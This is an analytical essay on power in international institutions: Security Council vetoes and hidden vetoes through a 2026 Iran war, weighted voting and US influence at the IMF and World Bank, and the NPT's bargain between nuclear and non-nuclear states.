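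The United States was nearly alone in its vetoes on Gaza. On 4 June 2025 it blocked a demand for a permanent ceasefire that all ten elected members had sponsored and all fourteen other Council members supported (Global Issues, *US vetoes Security Council resolution demanding permanent ceasefire in Gaza*, 2025). It vetoed another ceasefire draft in September, objecting that the text did not condemn Hamas or recognise Israel's right to defend itself (Global Issues, *Security Council*, 2025). The effect of these vetoes is hard to isolate because the United States was also Israel's main arms supplier. If it had abstained, Israel would have faced a formal demand to stop, but the Council would have struggled to enforce it without American help.

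The Iran war of 2026 began on 28 February with American and Israeli attacks. Iran struck targets in more than ten countries and obstructed shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which usually carries a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the Council condemned Iran's attacks on its neighbours by 13 votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. It did not condemn the attacks that started the war, and the United States could have vetoed any draft that did.

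Bahrain then proposed a resolution to reopen the strait. *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution aimed at reopening the Strait* (Lederer and Amiri, 2026) reports that the first version authorised "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for force. After Russia, China and France objected, Bahrain limited the authorisation to defensive means, and then removed it altogether. The final version demanded that Iran stop its attacks, but only encouraged states to coordinate defensive efforts such as escorting merchant ships. Eleven members voted for it on 7 April, but Russia and China vetoed it. Lederer and Amiri doubt that passing it would have affected the war, so most of the harm came earlier, when the threat of a veto led Bahrain to remove the provisions that might have mattered.

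### The hidden veto

Diplomats call it a hidden or pocket veto when the threat of a veto keeps a draft from a vote or forces its sponsors to weaken it. No count of vetoes includes these cases. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) gives an example from the same war. Bahrain and the United States had a final draft on clearing mines from the Strait of Hormuz ready for a vote, but they never put it to one. Only one draft had failed by veto in 2026 when the forecast appeared, so the official count understated the veto's effect.

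Security Council Report lists Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where explicit or implied veto threats prevented serious action during mass atrocities. Such claims are difficult to check because sponsors usually circulate a draft as an official document only when they expect it to pass. A threat may also be no more than a hint in a private conversation, which the member can later deny. Security Council Report suggests that an impartial institute should interview Council members regularly and record which state made each threat, how, and what the draft would have said.

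Even a full record would omit resolutions that governments never drafted because they expected a veto. It might also include failures wrongly blamed on the veto, since members who did not want to send troops or money can say afterwards that a resolution was impossible. The hidden veto makes the total harm larger than the public record suggests, but nobody knows by how much.

### What strong states can do without the Council

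A veto is worth less when the state that wants to act can go ahead anyway. Erik Voeten's *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (2001) models this situation. In the model, a superpower would like the Council's approval but can also act alone or with its allies. The other veto holders know this, so they compare a proposed resolution with what the superpower would do without one.

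An example with invented numbers shows how this changes the result. On a scale where 0 is no action and 100 is the full military campaign the United States wants, Russia prefers 20. Each government likes an outcome less the further it is from its preferred point. If the United States can act only through the Council, Russia will accept anything up to 40, which is as far from 20 as no action is, and will veto anything above that.

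Now suppose the United States could carry out a campaign at 80 alone, but would lose the equivalent of 15 points in foreign help and goodwill. Going alone would then be worth as much to it as a resolution at 65. Russia would prefer any resolution between 65 and 80 to a unilateral campaign at 80, so both governments gain from a deal in that range. Russia therefore lets through a measure that it likes less than no action. The threat to go alone works only if the United States would lose little enough by doing so. If it would lose more than 40 points, it would do better to accept a resolution at 40, and Russia could safely hold out for that.

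On this model, the 1990s were quiet because the United States was so strong that a veto might not have stopped it, which gave other members a reason to bargain over the terms of its actions. Agreement in the Council may therefore have reflected American power as much as shared aims. Bargaining can still fail if the other members doubt that the United States would act without their approval, or if they see more value in refusing it. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation, because it expected a veto from Russia and perhaps China.

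By the time of the Hormuz vote in 2026, the United States had already acted, and the draft resolution would not have restrained it. Russia and China therefore had little to gain by letting the resolution through, but they could still withhold the Council's approval. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, defended the veto on this ground, warning that resolutions must not give "a veneer of legitimacy" to unauthorised military operations (United Nations, *UN / STRAIT OF HORMUZ VETO*).

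Voeten's argument also implies that the five permanent members' vetoes are worth different amounts, even though their voting-power indices are identical. Any of them can block a resolution, but only a few can credibly threaten to carry out a large military operation without one. Britain and France have the same formal power as the United States but far less ability to act alone.

### Ways around the veto

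*Uniting for Peace*, a General Assembly resolution adopted in November 1950 during the Korean War, lets the Assembly take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members stops the Security Council from acting. Any nine Council members can refer the matter, and no one can veto the referral because it counts as procedural. A majority of the Assembly can also call an emergency session. The Assembly can then recommend collective measures by a two-thirds vote, but cannot order them.

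The procedure worked best in 1956, after Britain and France joined Israel in attacking Egypt over the Suez Canal and vetoed the Council's response. The Assembly demanded a ceasefire and created the UN's first armed peacekeeping force, and Britain and France withdrew. The Assembly gave them a way out, but they also had a strong reason to leave because the United States was pressing them hard, including by withholding financial support while the pound was under strain.

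The Security Council has referred eight crises to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, most recently Ukraine in February 2022, forty years after the previous referral. The Assembly has started the procedure itself five times. It has recommended military force only once, for Korea in 1951, and scholars disagree about whether that recommendation added anything to what the Council had already decided.

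Recent sessions have had more modest results. The Assembly recommended a register of war damage in Ukraine, which the Council of Europe, a separate body of European states, set up in The Hague in May 2023. The register records claims but can't make Russia pay them. The Assembly also demanded a ceasefire in Gaza but couldn't enforce one.

The General Assembly does not always need the *Uniting for Peace* procedure. The lawyer Larry Johnson has argued that the original reasons for it no longer apply, because the Assembly now meets throughout the year and discusses crises while the Council is still dealing with them. In 2016, the Assembly set up a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without invoking the procedure. This preserved evidence for future trials but did not replace the referral to the International Criminal Court that Russia and China had blocked.

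In April 2022 the Assembly adopted Liechtenstein's proposal to meet within ten working days of every veto, unless an emergency session is already considering the same situation. The United States, Britain and France were among the 83 sponsors. The proposal placed little burden on Britain and France, since neither had cast a veto for more than thirty years, and it drew attention to Russia's veto on Ukraine two months earlier. Members do not have to explain their vetoes, but up to March 2026 every member that cast one had chosen to speak.

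The Assembly had held 13 such debates by the end of 2025. They have made the reasons for vetoes more public without making vetoes rare. Permanent members blocked 17 drafts and three amendments between the rule's adoption and September 2025, though the prospect of a debate may have discouraged other vetoes. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said at a debate in October 2026 that the rule "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

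The Charter already limits the veto. Article 27(3), which originated at Yalta, requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on its peaceful settlement, but members seldom observe this rule. They followed it eight times between 1946 and 1951, but one scholar found 16 breaches between 1952 and 1990. In a rare later case of compliance, in 1960, Argentina did not vote on its complaint that Israel had taken the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentine territory.

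When Russia voted on Crimea in 2014, no other Council member objected that it should have abstained. Security Council Report suggests that the other permanent members may have wanted to protect their own freedom to vote in later disputes. Members can also evade the rule because the Charter does not define a "party to a dispute", and they can describe a dispute as a "situation" instead. In March 2026 Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft Assembly resolution to define the term (Security Council Report, *April 2026 Monthly Forecast*, 2026).

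Strict enforcement of the abstention rule would affect fewer vetoes than its supporters may hope. Russia would have to abstain on drafts about settling its dispute with Ukraine peacefully, but it could still veto sanctions or force. The United States could keep vetoing drafts on Gaza unless "party" were defined to include a close ally of one side.

Other efforts rely on voluntary restraint. In 2001 an international commission set up by Canada proposed that permanent members should not veto military action to protect civilians when their vital interests were not at stake. The exception for vital interests covered many of the cases in which a veto was most likely. The 2005 World Summit left veto restraint out of its declaration on mass atrocities, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States.

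Two pledges followed in 2015. The first, proposed by France and Mexico, asks the permanent members to agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have supported it. The second is a code of conduct open to all states, whose 130 supporters promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain insisted on the word "credible", which leaves each government to judge whether a draft qualifies. Britain and France have signed the code. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, have signed neither pledge.

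## How do the IMF and the World Bank turn economic size into votes, and whom has this served?

The United Nations Charter names the five states that hold a veto, but the founding treaties of the IMF and the World Bank tie votes to money. In principle, a member's influence therefore rises and falls with its economy. The IMF lends to governments short of foreign currency, usually on condition that they change their policies. The World Bank finances development. Each has about 190 members, and the G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Italy and Canada) hold about two fifths of the votes in each.

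### From quotas to votes

An IMF member's quota determines its contribution and most of its votes. According to the IMF (2026), it also guides how much the member can borrow and sets its share of any general issue of special drawing rights (SDRs), the Fund's unit of account. A small quota therefore limits both a country's voting power and its access to loans.

The Fund uses a formula agreed in 2008 to judge how large each quota should be. With each variable expressed as a share of the world total, the calculation is

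(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95,

and the Fund then rescales the results so that they add up to 100 per cent.

Forethought explains the formula's four variables. GDP is weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent at rates that correct for lower prices in poorer countries. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its holdings of gold and foreign currency. The formula therefore reflects both a country's ability to contribute and its likely need to borrow, since an economy with unstable receipts is more likely to run out of foreign currency.

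The exponent of 0.95, which the IMF's *Quotas* glossary calls a compression factor, slightly narrows the gaps between countries. A country whose weighted average is 200 times another's gets a calculated share about 153 times as large.

The quota formula only guides negotiations. Any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes and the consent of each member whose quota would change (IMF 2023). A country's voting share can therefore lag far behind its share of the world economy. China produced 17.7 per cent of world output in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026), but has about 6 per cent of the votes in each institution.

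Each IMF member has one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus 1,452 basic votes. The IMF sets basic votes at 5.502 per cent of all votes and divides them equally among members. The World Bank's main lending arm, the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), gives members one vote per share of its capital and equal basic votes, which make up 5.55 per cent of the total (World Bank, *EDS15 IBRD Voting Power*, 2026). In April 2026, each member had 857 basic votes. Palau, the smallest shareholder, had 873 votes in total, only 16 of them from its shares.

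| Member | IMF votes, 2026 (%) | IBRD votes, 16 April 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.49 | 15.98 |
| Japan | 6.14 | 6.88 |
| China | 6.08 | 5.75 |
| India | 2.63 | 2.95 |
| South Sudan | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Burundi | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The IBRD figures come from the World Bank's *Subscriptions and Voting Power of Member Countries*. Eight of the poorest African members (Burundi, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Malawi, Mozambique, Niger, Somalia and South Sudan) together have 0.66 per cent of the votes. More than 200 million people live in those countries, while the Netherlands has about 18 million people and 1.88 per cent of the votes.

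Raising the basic votes would help the poorest members only a little. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank shareholding review must deliver a better deal for African governments* (2025) points out that even if basic votes doubled or tripled as a share of the total, capital would still determine the great majority of votes. Tripling that share would raise Burundi's voting share from 0.07 to about 0.13 per cent. But it would also cut the American share at the IBRD to about 14.2 per cent, below the level needed to block the largest decisions.

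Members seldom cast their votes directly. The IMF's Executive Board, which approves its loans, has 25 directors. In 2020 eight members had their own director, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020): the United States, China, Japan, Germany, France, Britain, Russia and Saudi Arabia. The other members shared directors. Two directors represented 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa until the region gained a third in November 2024. A shared director casts all the group's votes as a block, so a country's votes may be cast for a position it opposes.

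### What a sixth of the votes can block

The United States can block the IMF's largest decisions alone, because they need 85 per cent of the votes and it holds more than 15 per cent. These decisions include changing quotas and amending the IMF's founding treaty.

Other members can block a decision only by combining their votes. Japan, China and India fall just short with a combined 14.85 per cent, but Germany, France, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands have enough with 16 per cent. The threshold therefore protects Europe too, provided its governments agree.

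The American veto covers less at the World Bank. Amending the IBRD's treaty takes 85 per cent of the votes, but increasing its capital takes only 75, so the United States cannot block an increase alone. At the International Development Association (IDA), the arm that gives grants and cheap loans to the poorest countries, the United States has 9.52 per cent of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*. Amending the IDA's treaty takes three fifths of the members holding four fifths of the votes, and no country has enough votes to block an amendment alone.

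IMF loans need only a simple majority. The G7 have 41 per cent of the votes. With Spain, the Netherlands, South Korea, Australia, Belgium and Switzerland, they would have more than half, so thirteen rich countries out of 191 members could form a majority. On the Board, these countries' votes can't simply be added together, because some of those six share a director with poorer countries.

Members with a majority of the votes can also decide whom the Fund deals with. In April 2026 the Fund resumed dealings with Venezuela after members with most of the voting power established relations with the country.

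Under the formal voting rules, then, the United States can neither approve nor block a loan alone, so its influence over lending must come from something other than its veto.

### Who runs the Fund and the Bank

A European has always headed the IMF, and an American citizen has always headed the World Bank. Neither institution's treaty requires this. In 1946 American officials thought that Wall Street would buy the Bank's bonds only if an American ran it, and that other governments would not accept Americans heading both institutions. By custom, an American has also held the IMF's second-ranking post.

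The arrangement lasts because the United States and Europe support each other's candidates. At the IMF, the United States and the eleven largest European members have about 42 per cent of the votes, so they need few others for a majority. In 2012 candidates from outside the United States stood for the World Bank presidency for the first time. José Antonio Ocampo of Colombia withdrew, and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, Nigeria's finance minister, lost to the American nominee, Jim Yong Kim.

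Europe does not have a free choice of IMF head, either. In 2000 the American government rejected Germany's first candidate, Caio Koch-Weser, and the Europeans put forward Horst Köhler instead. In April 2026 the IMF's ministerial committee endorsed a principle that the selection should be "open, inclusive, merit-based, and transparent". Other members can cite this principle when the post next falls vacant, though it does not rule out a European. At a lower level, a Chinese citizen has by custom held one of the IMF's deputy managing directorships since 2011.

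### Formal rules and informal control

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone offers an explanation of American influence over lending. He distinguishes the formal rules, which allocate votes, from informal control, which lets the leading state override the usual procedure when it cares strongly about a case. Otherwise, that state leaves the staff and the other members to follow the rules.

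Stone argues that the United States, as the leading state, draws influence over the IMF from its outside options. It could lend to a friendly government directly or organise a rescue with a few allies. If it did so regularly, the IMF would be worth less to everyone, so the other members let the United States have its way in the cases that matter most to it. In return, they get a larger share of the votes than their economic weight would justify, and predictable treatment in ordinary cases. The United States has to hold back, because members would stop valuing the rules if it set them aside too often.

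The United States produces about a quarter of world output but has a sixth of the votes. According to the Congressional Research Service, Washington chose to let its share fall as new members joined, which reduced its financial commitment, while keeping enough votes to protect its veto.

Informal control works through the way decisions are prepared. In *The High Politics of IMF Lending*, Thacker (1999) describes how the staff avoid proposing loans they expect the Board to reject. The managing director usually judges the "sense of the meeting" from directors' comments and voting power instead of calling a vote. Directors may also hesitate to oppose a loan that the United States favours, in case it later opposes one of theirs.

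Mexico's crisis illustrates the theory. In February 1995, after the American government had pressed for a rescue, the IMF approved a loan of $17.8 billion, then the largest in its history. Several European directors abstained, complaining that they had had little time to consider it.

China, like the United States, has informal influence at the World Bank. Chinese officials reportedly blocked a Bank report that recommended reforming China's state-owned companies, and pressed staff to improve the country's rating in a leading publication. In 2021 the US Congress told American representatives to seek an early end to the Bank's lending to China, although a 2018 agreement lets the borrower decide when to stop borrowing. By October 2026 the Bank planned to end the lending, which the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called "an important milestone", as IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against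 'distortionary policies'* (2026) reports. American pressure may not have been decisive, since China's income had been above the Bank's threshold for discussing an end to loans since 2016, and the country had $3.5 trillion in foreign reserves.

Testing Stone's theory requires a measure of a country's importance to Washington that does not depend on whether Washington intervened or how the Fund treated the country. In *The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (2008), which covers programmes from 1992 to 2002, Stone used measures such as American aid. American influence reduced the number of policy areas in which the Fund set conditions, but only for countries that were important to the United States and vulnerable enough to call on its help. In ordinary cases the Fund's staff had broad discretion.

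### Do countries that help Washington get better treatment?

Thacker looked for American influence in IMF lending to developing countries from 1985 to 1994, using 746 observations, each covering one country in one year. He scored each country from 0 to 1 by how often it sided with the United States on the UN General Assembly votes that the US State Department lists as most important. He then estimated the chance of a loan from that score, its latest change, and about twenty economic measures such as debt and reserves.

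Moving closer to the United States raised a country's chance of a loan, though its general closeness made no clear difference. A country with average economic figures that had sided with Washington half the time had about a 10 per cent chance of a loan if its voting stayed the same, and 18 per cent if its alignment score rose to 0.75. Few countries moved that far in a year. A rise of one standard deviation, about 0.16, would increase the chance to about 14 per cent.

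In the model, a country that moved from never agreeing to agreeing half the time even had a better chance (21 per cent) than one that always agreed (15 per cent). This suggests that Washington rewarded changes of vote more than existing loyalty. American exports to a country and American investment there had no clear effect.

*Models of IMF lending* summarises another explanation, from Erica Gould. Countries that start voting with the United States may also be democratising or reforming their economies, and the Fund may lend to them for that reason. Thacker's own example of Argentina fits both explanations. In the early 1990s its government moved from one of the most anti-American voting records in the UN to one like Turkey's. It was also selling state companies and opening its markets, which the IMF would have welcomed however Argentina voted.

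Elections to the Security Council provide a better test. Elected members serve two-year terms, and regional groups largely decide whose turn it is, so a country seldom gains a seat because its economy has changed. But once it has a seat, its vote immediately matters more to the great powers.

In *Does Membership on the UN Security Council Influence IMF Decisions?*, Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2006) applied this idea to 191 countries from 1951 to 2004. They controlled for economic and political factors and for lasting differences between countries. A temporary Council seat raised the probability of receiving an IMF programme by about 20 per cent. Members also seemed to face fewer conditions, although their loans were no larger. The published version, *Global horse trading* (2009), extended the data to 197 countries and reached similar conclusions. In a 2015 article on up to 314 programmes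 between 1992 and 2008, the same researchers estimated that Council members received about 30 per cent fewer conditions.

The individual cases are weaker evidence than the statistics. Tanzania had never had an IMF programme when it ran for the Council in 1974. It then received two loans without policy conditions and, in August 1975, a third with mild ones. During 1975 it voted with the United States, Japan, Britain and France on every resolution that passed. In 1976 it supported several on which the United States abstained, and the Fund never paid out the third loan. Although this looks like a bargain that broke down, the two unconditional loans came from a special facility for countries hit by rising oil prices, which attached almost no conditions for any borrower.

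Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker had already found a similar pattern in aid by comparing the same countries on and off the Security Council. Their published estimates of 2006 show American aid rising by 59 per cent when a country was elected and UN development aid by 8 per cent. The 2005 draft that Dreher and colleagues cite gave 54 and 7 per cent. Aid rose most in years when the Council dealt with major events and fell back when the country's term ended. This timing makes it hard to argue that the countries received more aid because they needed more. The increase in UN aid came mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, over which the United States has long had strong influence.

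Researchers later studied how elected members voted between 1946 and 2015. Allies of the United States that voted with it received more American aid. Countries less close to Washington received IMF and World Bank loans for doing the same, and countries that voted against the United States got neither. One possible reason for using loans with less friendly governments is that American voters might object to direct aid, whereas a loan from an international body attracts less attention.

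Other findings are less consistent. Thomas Oatley and Jason Yackee found that closer American allies received larger IMF loans between 1985 and 1998, but the result depended partly on how they set up the model. Their work also suggests that countries owing more to American banks received larger loans, whereas Thacker found no sign that the Fund favoured big debtors. It is also unclear how many votes the money buys, since several studies find no link between American aid and voting in the General Assembly.

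Overall, the evidence supports a limited version of the charge that the IMF serves American foreign policy. Countries that are strategically useful to the United States are more likely to get a programme and tend to get easier terms, but governments borrow mainly because of economic trouble. Stone's theory predicts strong influence in a few cases and almost none in the rest, a pattern that averages across all borrowers may conceal.

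### Have the programmes worked?

The Fund's central task is to help countries through crises, and demand for its loans rises with each one. In April 2026, after the war in the Middle East raised energy prices and disrupted supplies, the Fund expected at least a dozen countries to seek new programmes. It estimated that members might need $20 billion to $50 billion in support.

Those countries were already in trouble when they asked for help, so a programme's effect is hard to measure. Suppose a country in crisis would shrink by 4 per cent without a loan and shrinks by 1 per cent with one, while its untroubled neighbours grow by 3 per cent. The loan has added three percentage points to the country's growth, but a researcher who compared the country with its neighbours would conclude that the loan had reduced growth by four.

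Researchers have tried several ways around this problem, and *IMF Lending and Economic Growth* (2015) collects some of their conflicting results. Louis Dicks-Mireaux and colleagues (2000) estimated how borrowers would have fared without programmes and found that lending helped growth. James Vreeland (2003) made a similar comparison by a different method and found that lending hurt growth. Axel Dreher (2005) also found harm, but less where governments complied with the loan conditions. The conditions may have helped, or governments may have complied only when they were in a strong enough position.

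Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee (2005) used countries' political ties to the Fund's main shareholders to estimate how its lending affects growth, and found that lending reduced it. Their method treats the extra loans that those ties bring as if they were assigned roughly at random, which requires that the ties affect growth only by making a loan more likely. Gould's objection applies here too. If countries with closer ties to Washington are also reforming, the ties affect growth in other ways and the method fails. Even if the method succeeds, it measures the effect of loans that countries received for political reasons, and these may work less well than loans based on need.

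Muhammet Bas and Stone (2014) directly modelled governments' choice to borrow. They found that the governments most eager to enter programmes had the worst prospects. After allowing for this, they estimated that programmes raised growth on average. Whether programmes appear to raise or lower growth thus depends on how researchers estimate what would have happened without them, and no method is generally accepted.

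Growth figures also leave out who gains and who loses. In the 2003 study, Vreeland found that programmes shifted income from labour to owners of capital. Using data on 81 developing countries from 1986 to 2016, Glen Biglaiser and Ronald McGauvran (2022) found that poverty rose under programmes that required structural reforms, such as privatisation and changes to labour markets or pensions. Conditions that dealt only with budgets and monetary policy did less harm. These studies also face the problem that poverty tends to rise in a crisis anyway, but that does not so easily explain the difference between types of condition.

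Politically motivated lending can still succeed. In 2013 Dreher, Stephan Klasen, Vreeland and Werker compared World Bank evaluators' ratings of completed projects. Projects that began while a country sat on the Security Council were rated no lower on average than other projects. They received lower ratings only where the country's economy was already vulnerable when the project began.

Greece's first rescue, in May 2010, shows how difficult it can be to tell whom a loan has helped. European governments and the IMF lent it €110 billion, €30 billion of it from the Fund. The Fund's rules allowed loans this large only if the borrower's debt was very likely to be sustainable. The staff could not say that about Greece's debt, so the Board created an exception for crises that might spread to other countries. Directors from Switzerland, Brazil, India, Russia and Argentina were unhappy that private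 creditors would not take losses, though the Greek government did not want them to.

By February 2012 Dutch, French and German banks had cut their holdings of Greek debt from €122 billion to €66 billion. That spring, private creditors who still held Greek bonds lost more than half of the bonds' value. According to the Fund's own 2013 review, the Greek economy shrank by 17 per cent between 2009 and 2012, while the Fund had forecast 5.5 per cent. The rescue may have prevented a wider banking crisis that would also have hurt Greece. But Greeks bore most of the cost, and foreign banks had time to reduce their holdings. The case also extends Stone's argument, since the main pressure to bend the rules came from Europe.

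### Lenders' votes and borrowers' burdens

The case for weighted votes is that governments will not put large sums under the control of those who want to borrow them. The origin of the International Development Association (IDA) gives this some support. In the 1950s developing countries campaigned for a development fund under the United Nations, where each state would have one vote. The rich countries refused to finance it on a large scale. In 1960 they instead created IDA within the World Bank, where they held most of the votes. Poor countries got the cheap loans they had asked for but did not control the lending.

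Borrowers also benefit from lenders' confidence. The IBRD raises most of its money by selling bonds, and it can borrow cheaply because rich members back it. If those members lost control and reduced their backing, poor countries would pay more for their loans.

Critics reply that borrowers live with the results. A programme may require a government to cut spending, raise taxes or devalue its currency, and the directors with the most votes rarely answer to the people affected. This mattered less in the Fund's early decades, when rich countries borrowed too. France took the first loan, in 1947, and Britain was still borrowing in 1976. A government that might need a loan itself has a reason to keep the conditions bearable. From the 1970s the Fund lent mostly to developing countries, and rich countries have had only a weak incentive of this kind, except during the euro crisis.

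Lending also costs the lenders less than their share of the votes might suggest. Borrowers have generally repaid the Fund's regular loans with interest, and members earn interest on most of what they subscribe. At the World Bank, interest from borrowers helps pay administrative costs. Forethought quotes the criticism that some large shareholders, above all the United States, now have influence out of proportion to what the Bank costs them. Their guarantees still have value because they would have to pay if many borrowers defaulted together.

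Equal votes would not remove the borrowers' disadvantage. A government that cannot pay for next month's fuel has a very poor disagreement point and would accept hard terms from almost any lender. The voting rules have more effect between crises, when members decide which policies the Fund will favour and when it may make exceptions. Poor countries have the least influence over those decisions, although they are the most likely to be subject to them.

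Lending countries sometimes accept less than a majority of the votes. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency, the World Bank Group's insurance arm, adjusts its votes so that developed and developing countries have equal totals. But it insures private investors against political risks and does not lend to governments, so its members have less reason to fear that borrowers will vote themselves easier terms.

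## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty's two classes of states exchange, and has the exchange held?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970, accepts the nuclear weapons of five states. In return for giving up nuclear weapons, the other parties received a right to civil nuclear energy and a promise of talks on disarmament. No other country can earn a place among the five, whereas a country whose economy grows can in principle win more votes at the IMF.

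### The terms, article by article

Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all done so. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only as a non-nuclear state and would have to give up its weapons. The same five countries hold the permanent seats on the Security Council, although the Communist government that tested China's bomb did not take China's seat until 1971.

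The table follows the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the version that the UN's disarmament office publishes.

| Article | The five nuclear-weapon states | All other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Must not transfer nuclear weapons or control over them, or help others acquire them | Must not receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons |
| III | No duty to accept inspection | Must accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material |
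| IV | May use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and should help others do so if able | The same |
| VI | Must negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |
| VIII | Each can block an amendment | Only those on the governing board of the inspection agency can |
| X | May withdraw at three months' notice | The same |

How the treaty's first two articles apply depends largely on the word "control". In the 1960s the United States kept nuclear weapons in West Germany for German forces to use if war broke out. The Germans were trained and equipped to deliver the weapons, but the Americans kept custody of them. American officials assured the Germans that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified records. Several NATO members still host American weapons under this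 interpretation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries out the inspections under Article III, known as safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none has gone to military use. No party may export nuclear material to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards will cover it.

Article IV makes the inspectors' job harder, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. In 1968 a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" under the treaty, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. Article X does little to prevent such a withdrawal, because the departing state judges for itself whether "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must notify the other parties and the Security Council and describe those events.

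The non-nuclear states made a much more precise promise than the nuclear states did. Their promise takes effect when they join, and inspectors check whether they keep it. The nuclear states' promise, in Article VI, sets no date, number of weapons or means of verification. Gibbons (2021) describes the article as a "watered down" response to calls for a commitment to disarm. Read literally, it requires the five nuclear states to negotiate but not to reach an agreement. The International Court of Justice went further in a non-binding advisory opinion in 1996, finding a duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

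### Who stayed out

The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, according to the IAEA roll call. France abstained, although it would be in the privileged class of nuclear states, as did India, Brazil and Argentina. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", as quoted in Arms Control Today's *THE NPT AT 50*. Brazil objected to losing the right to make nuclear explosives for civil engineering. The nuclear states promised in Article V to share the benefits of such explosions at low cost, but the technique never became practical.

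Some states refused to sign because of their neighbours. Pakistan would not sign unless India did, and India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, wanted to keep the option of a bomb because China already had one. Argentina and Chile would not sign unless Brazil did. Even American allies hesitated. Italian officials complained of "second-class status", and Australia's prime minister did not want to renounce the bomb for as long as 25 years, the treaty's original term.

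Most of these states eventually joined, France and China in 1992 and Argentina, Brazil and Chile later in the decade. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Israel and Pakistan, which all have nuclear weapons, never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

### A trade between classes, or a deal between superpowers?

The usual account of the treaty's origin describes a grand bargain, in which the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and eventual disarmament. A rival account describes a cartel, in which the United States and the Soviet Union protected their advantage by keeping others out. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) combines the two. In its model, the superpowers have to coerce some states into compliance, but they can do so only if most others comply willingly.

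An example with invented numbers shows why a country might agree to inferior status. Two neighbours each decide whether to build a bomb, and the entries show how good each outcome is for the first neighbour.

| | Neighbour abstains | Neighbour builds |
|---|---|---|
| First country abstains | 3 | 1 |
| First country builds | 4 | 2 |

Each country does better by building, whatever its neighbour does. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would get 3 if neither built. Now suppose that inspectors would expose any country that builds and the superpowers would impose a penalty worth 2. Building then yields 2 if the neighbour abstains and 0 if it builds. Abstaining yields more in either case, so both abstain. Verdier's *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* starts from this idea. It treats the spread of nuclear weapons as many such dilemmas between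 local rivals, which the superpowers manage with threats and bribes.

In the example, each country gains from the treaty because the other abstains, so neither needs a promise of disarmament to benefit. A government that valued being the only local nuclear power at 7 instead of 4 would need a penalty above 4 to deter it. The superpowers could punish a few such governments but not dozens, which is the point of Coe and Vaynman's synthesis.

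The drafting history supports part of each account. The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union presented in August 1967 contained no article on nuclear disarmament and no wording on safeguards, which is roughly what the two wanted when they negotiated alone. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* reports that Mexico then proposed stronger rights to peaceful technology and an article on regional nuclear-free zones, while Sweden pressed for an explicit mention of nuclear disarmament. The superpowers accepted versions of these proposals because a treaty with few signatures would have been little use to them. The dissertation *Into the bargain* concludes that superpower cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient.

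The cartel account better explains enforcement. Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and found support for their prediction that the two would apply pressure jointly. They also document private understandings between the two governments, who sometimes hid their cooperation. A voluntary exchange between the two classes of states would not have needed joint pressure or hidden cooperation.

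It is less clear why the superpowers changed course in the 1960s. They had earlier helped or tolerated some allies' nuclear ambitions, and the United States had considered a shared NATO nuclear force that would include West Germany. In Coe and Vaynman's view, France and China became more troublesome allies once they had the bomb, and both superpowers learned from this to oppose its spread. Leopoldo Nuti, a reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald 2017), gives more weight to Germany and to the Soviet Union's new ability to strike American cities. Each side then had stronger reasons to reach a settlement in Europe.

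Soviet conduct fits Nuti's explanation. In 1967 and 1968, India's criticism of the treaty annoyed Moscow, which feared that the criticism would encourage West Germany to stay out. A Soviet diplomat said privately that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany). When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, after West Germany had signed, the Soviet Union did not criticise it. The superpowers cooperated against the spread of weapons that threatened them and worried less about the spread of others.

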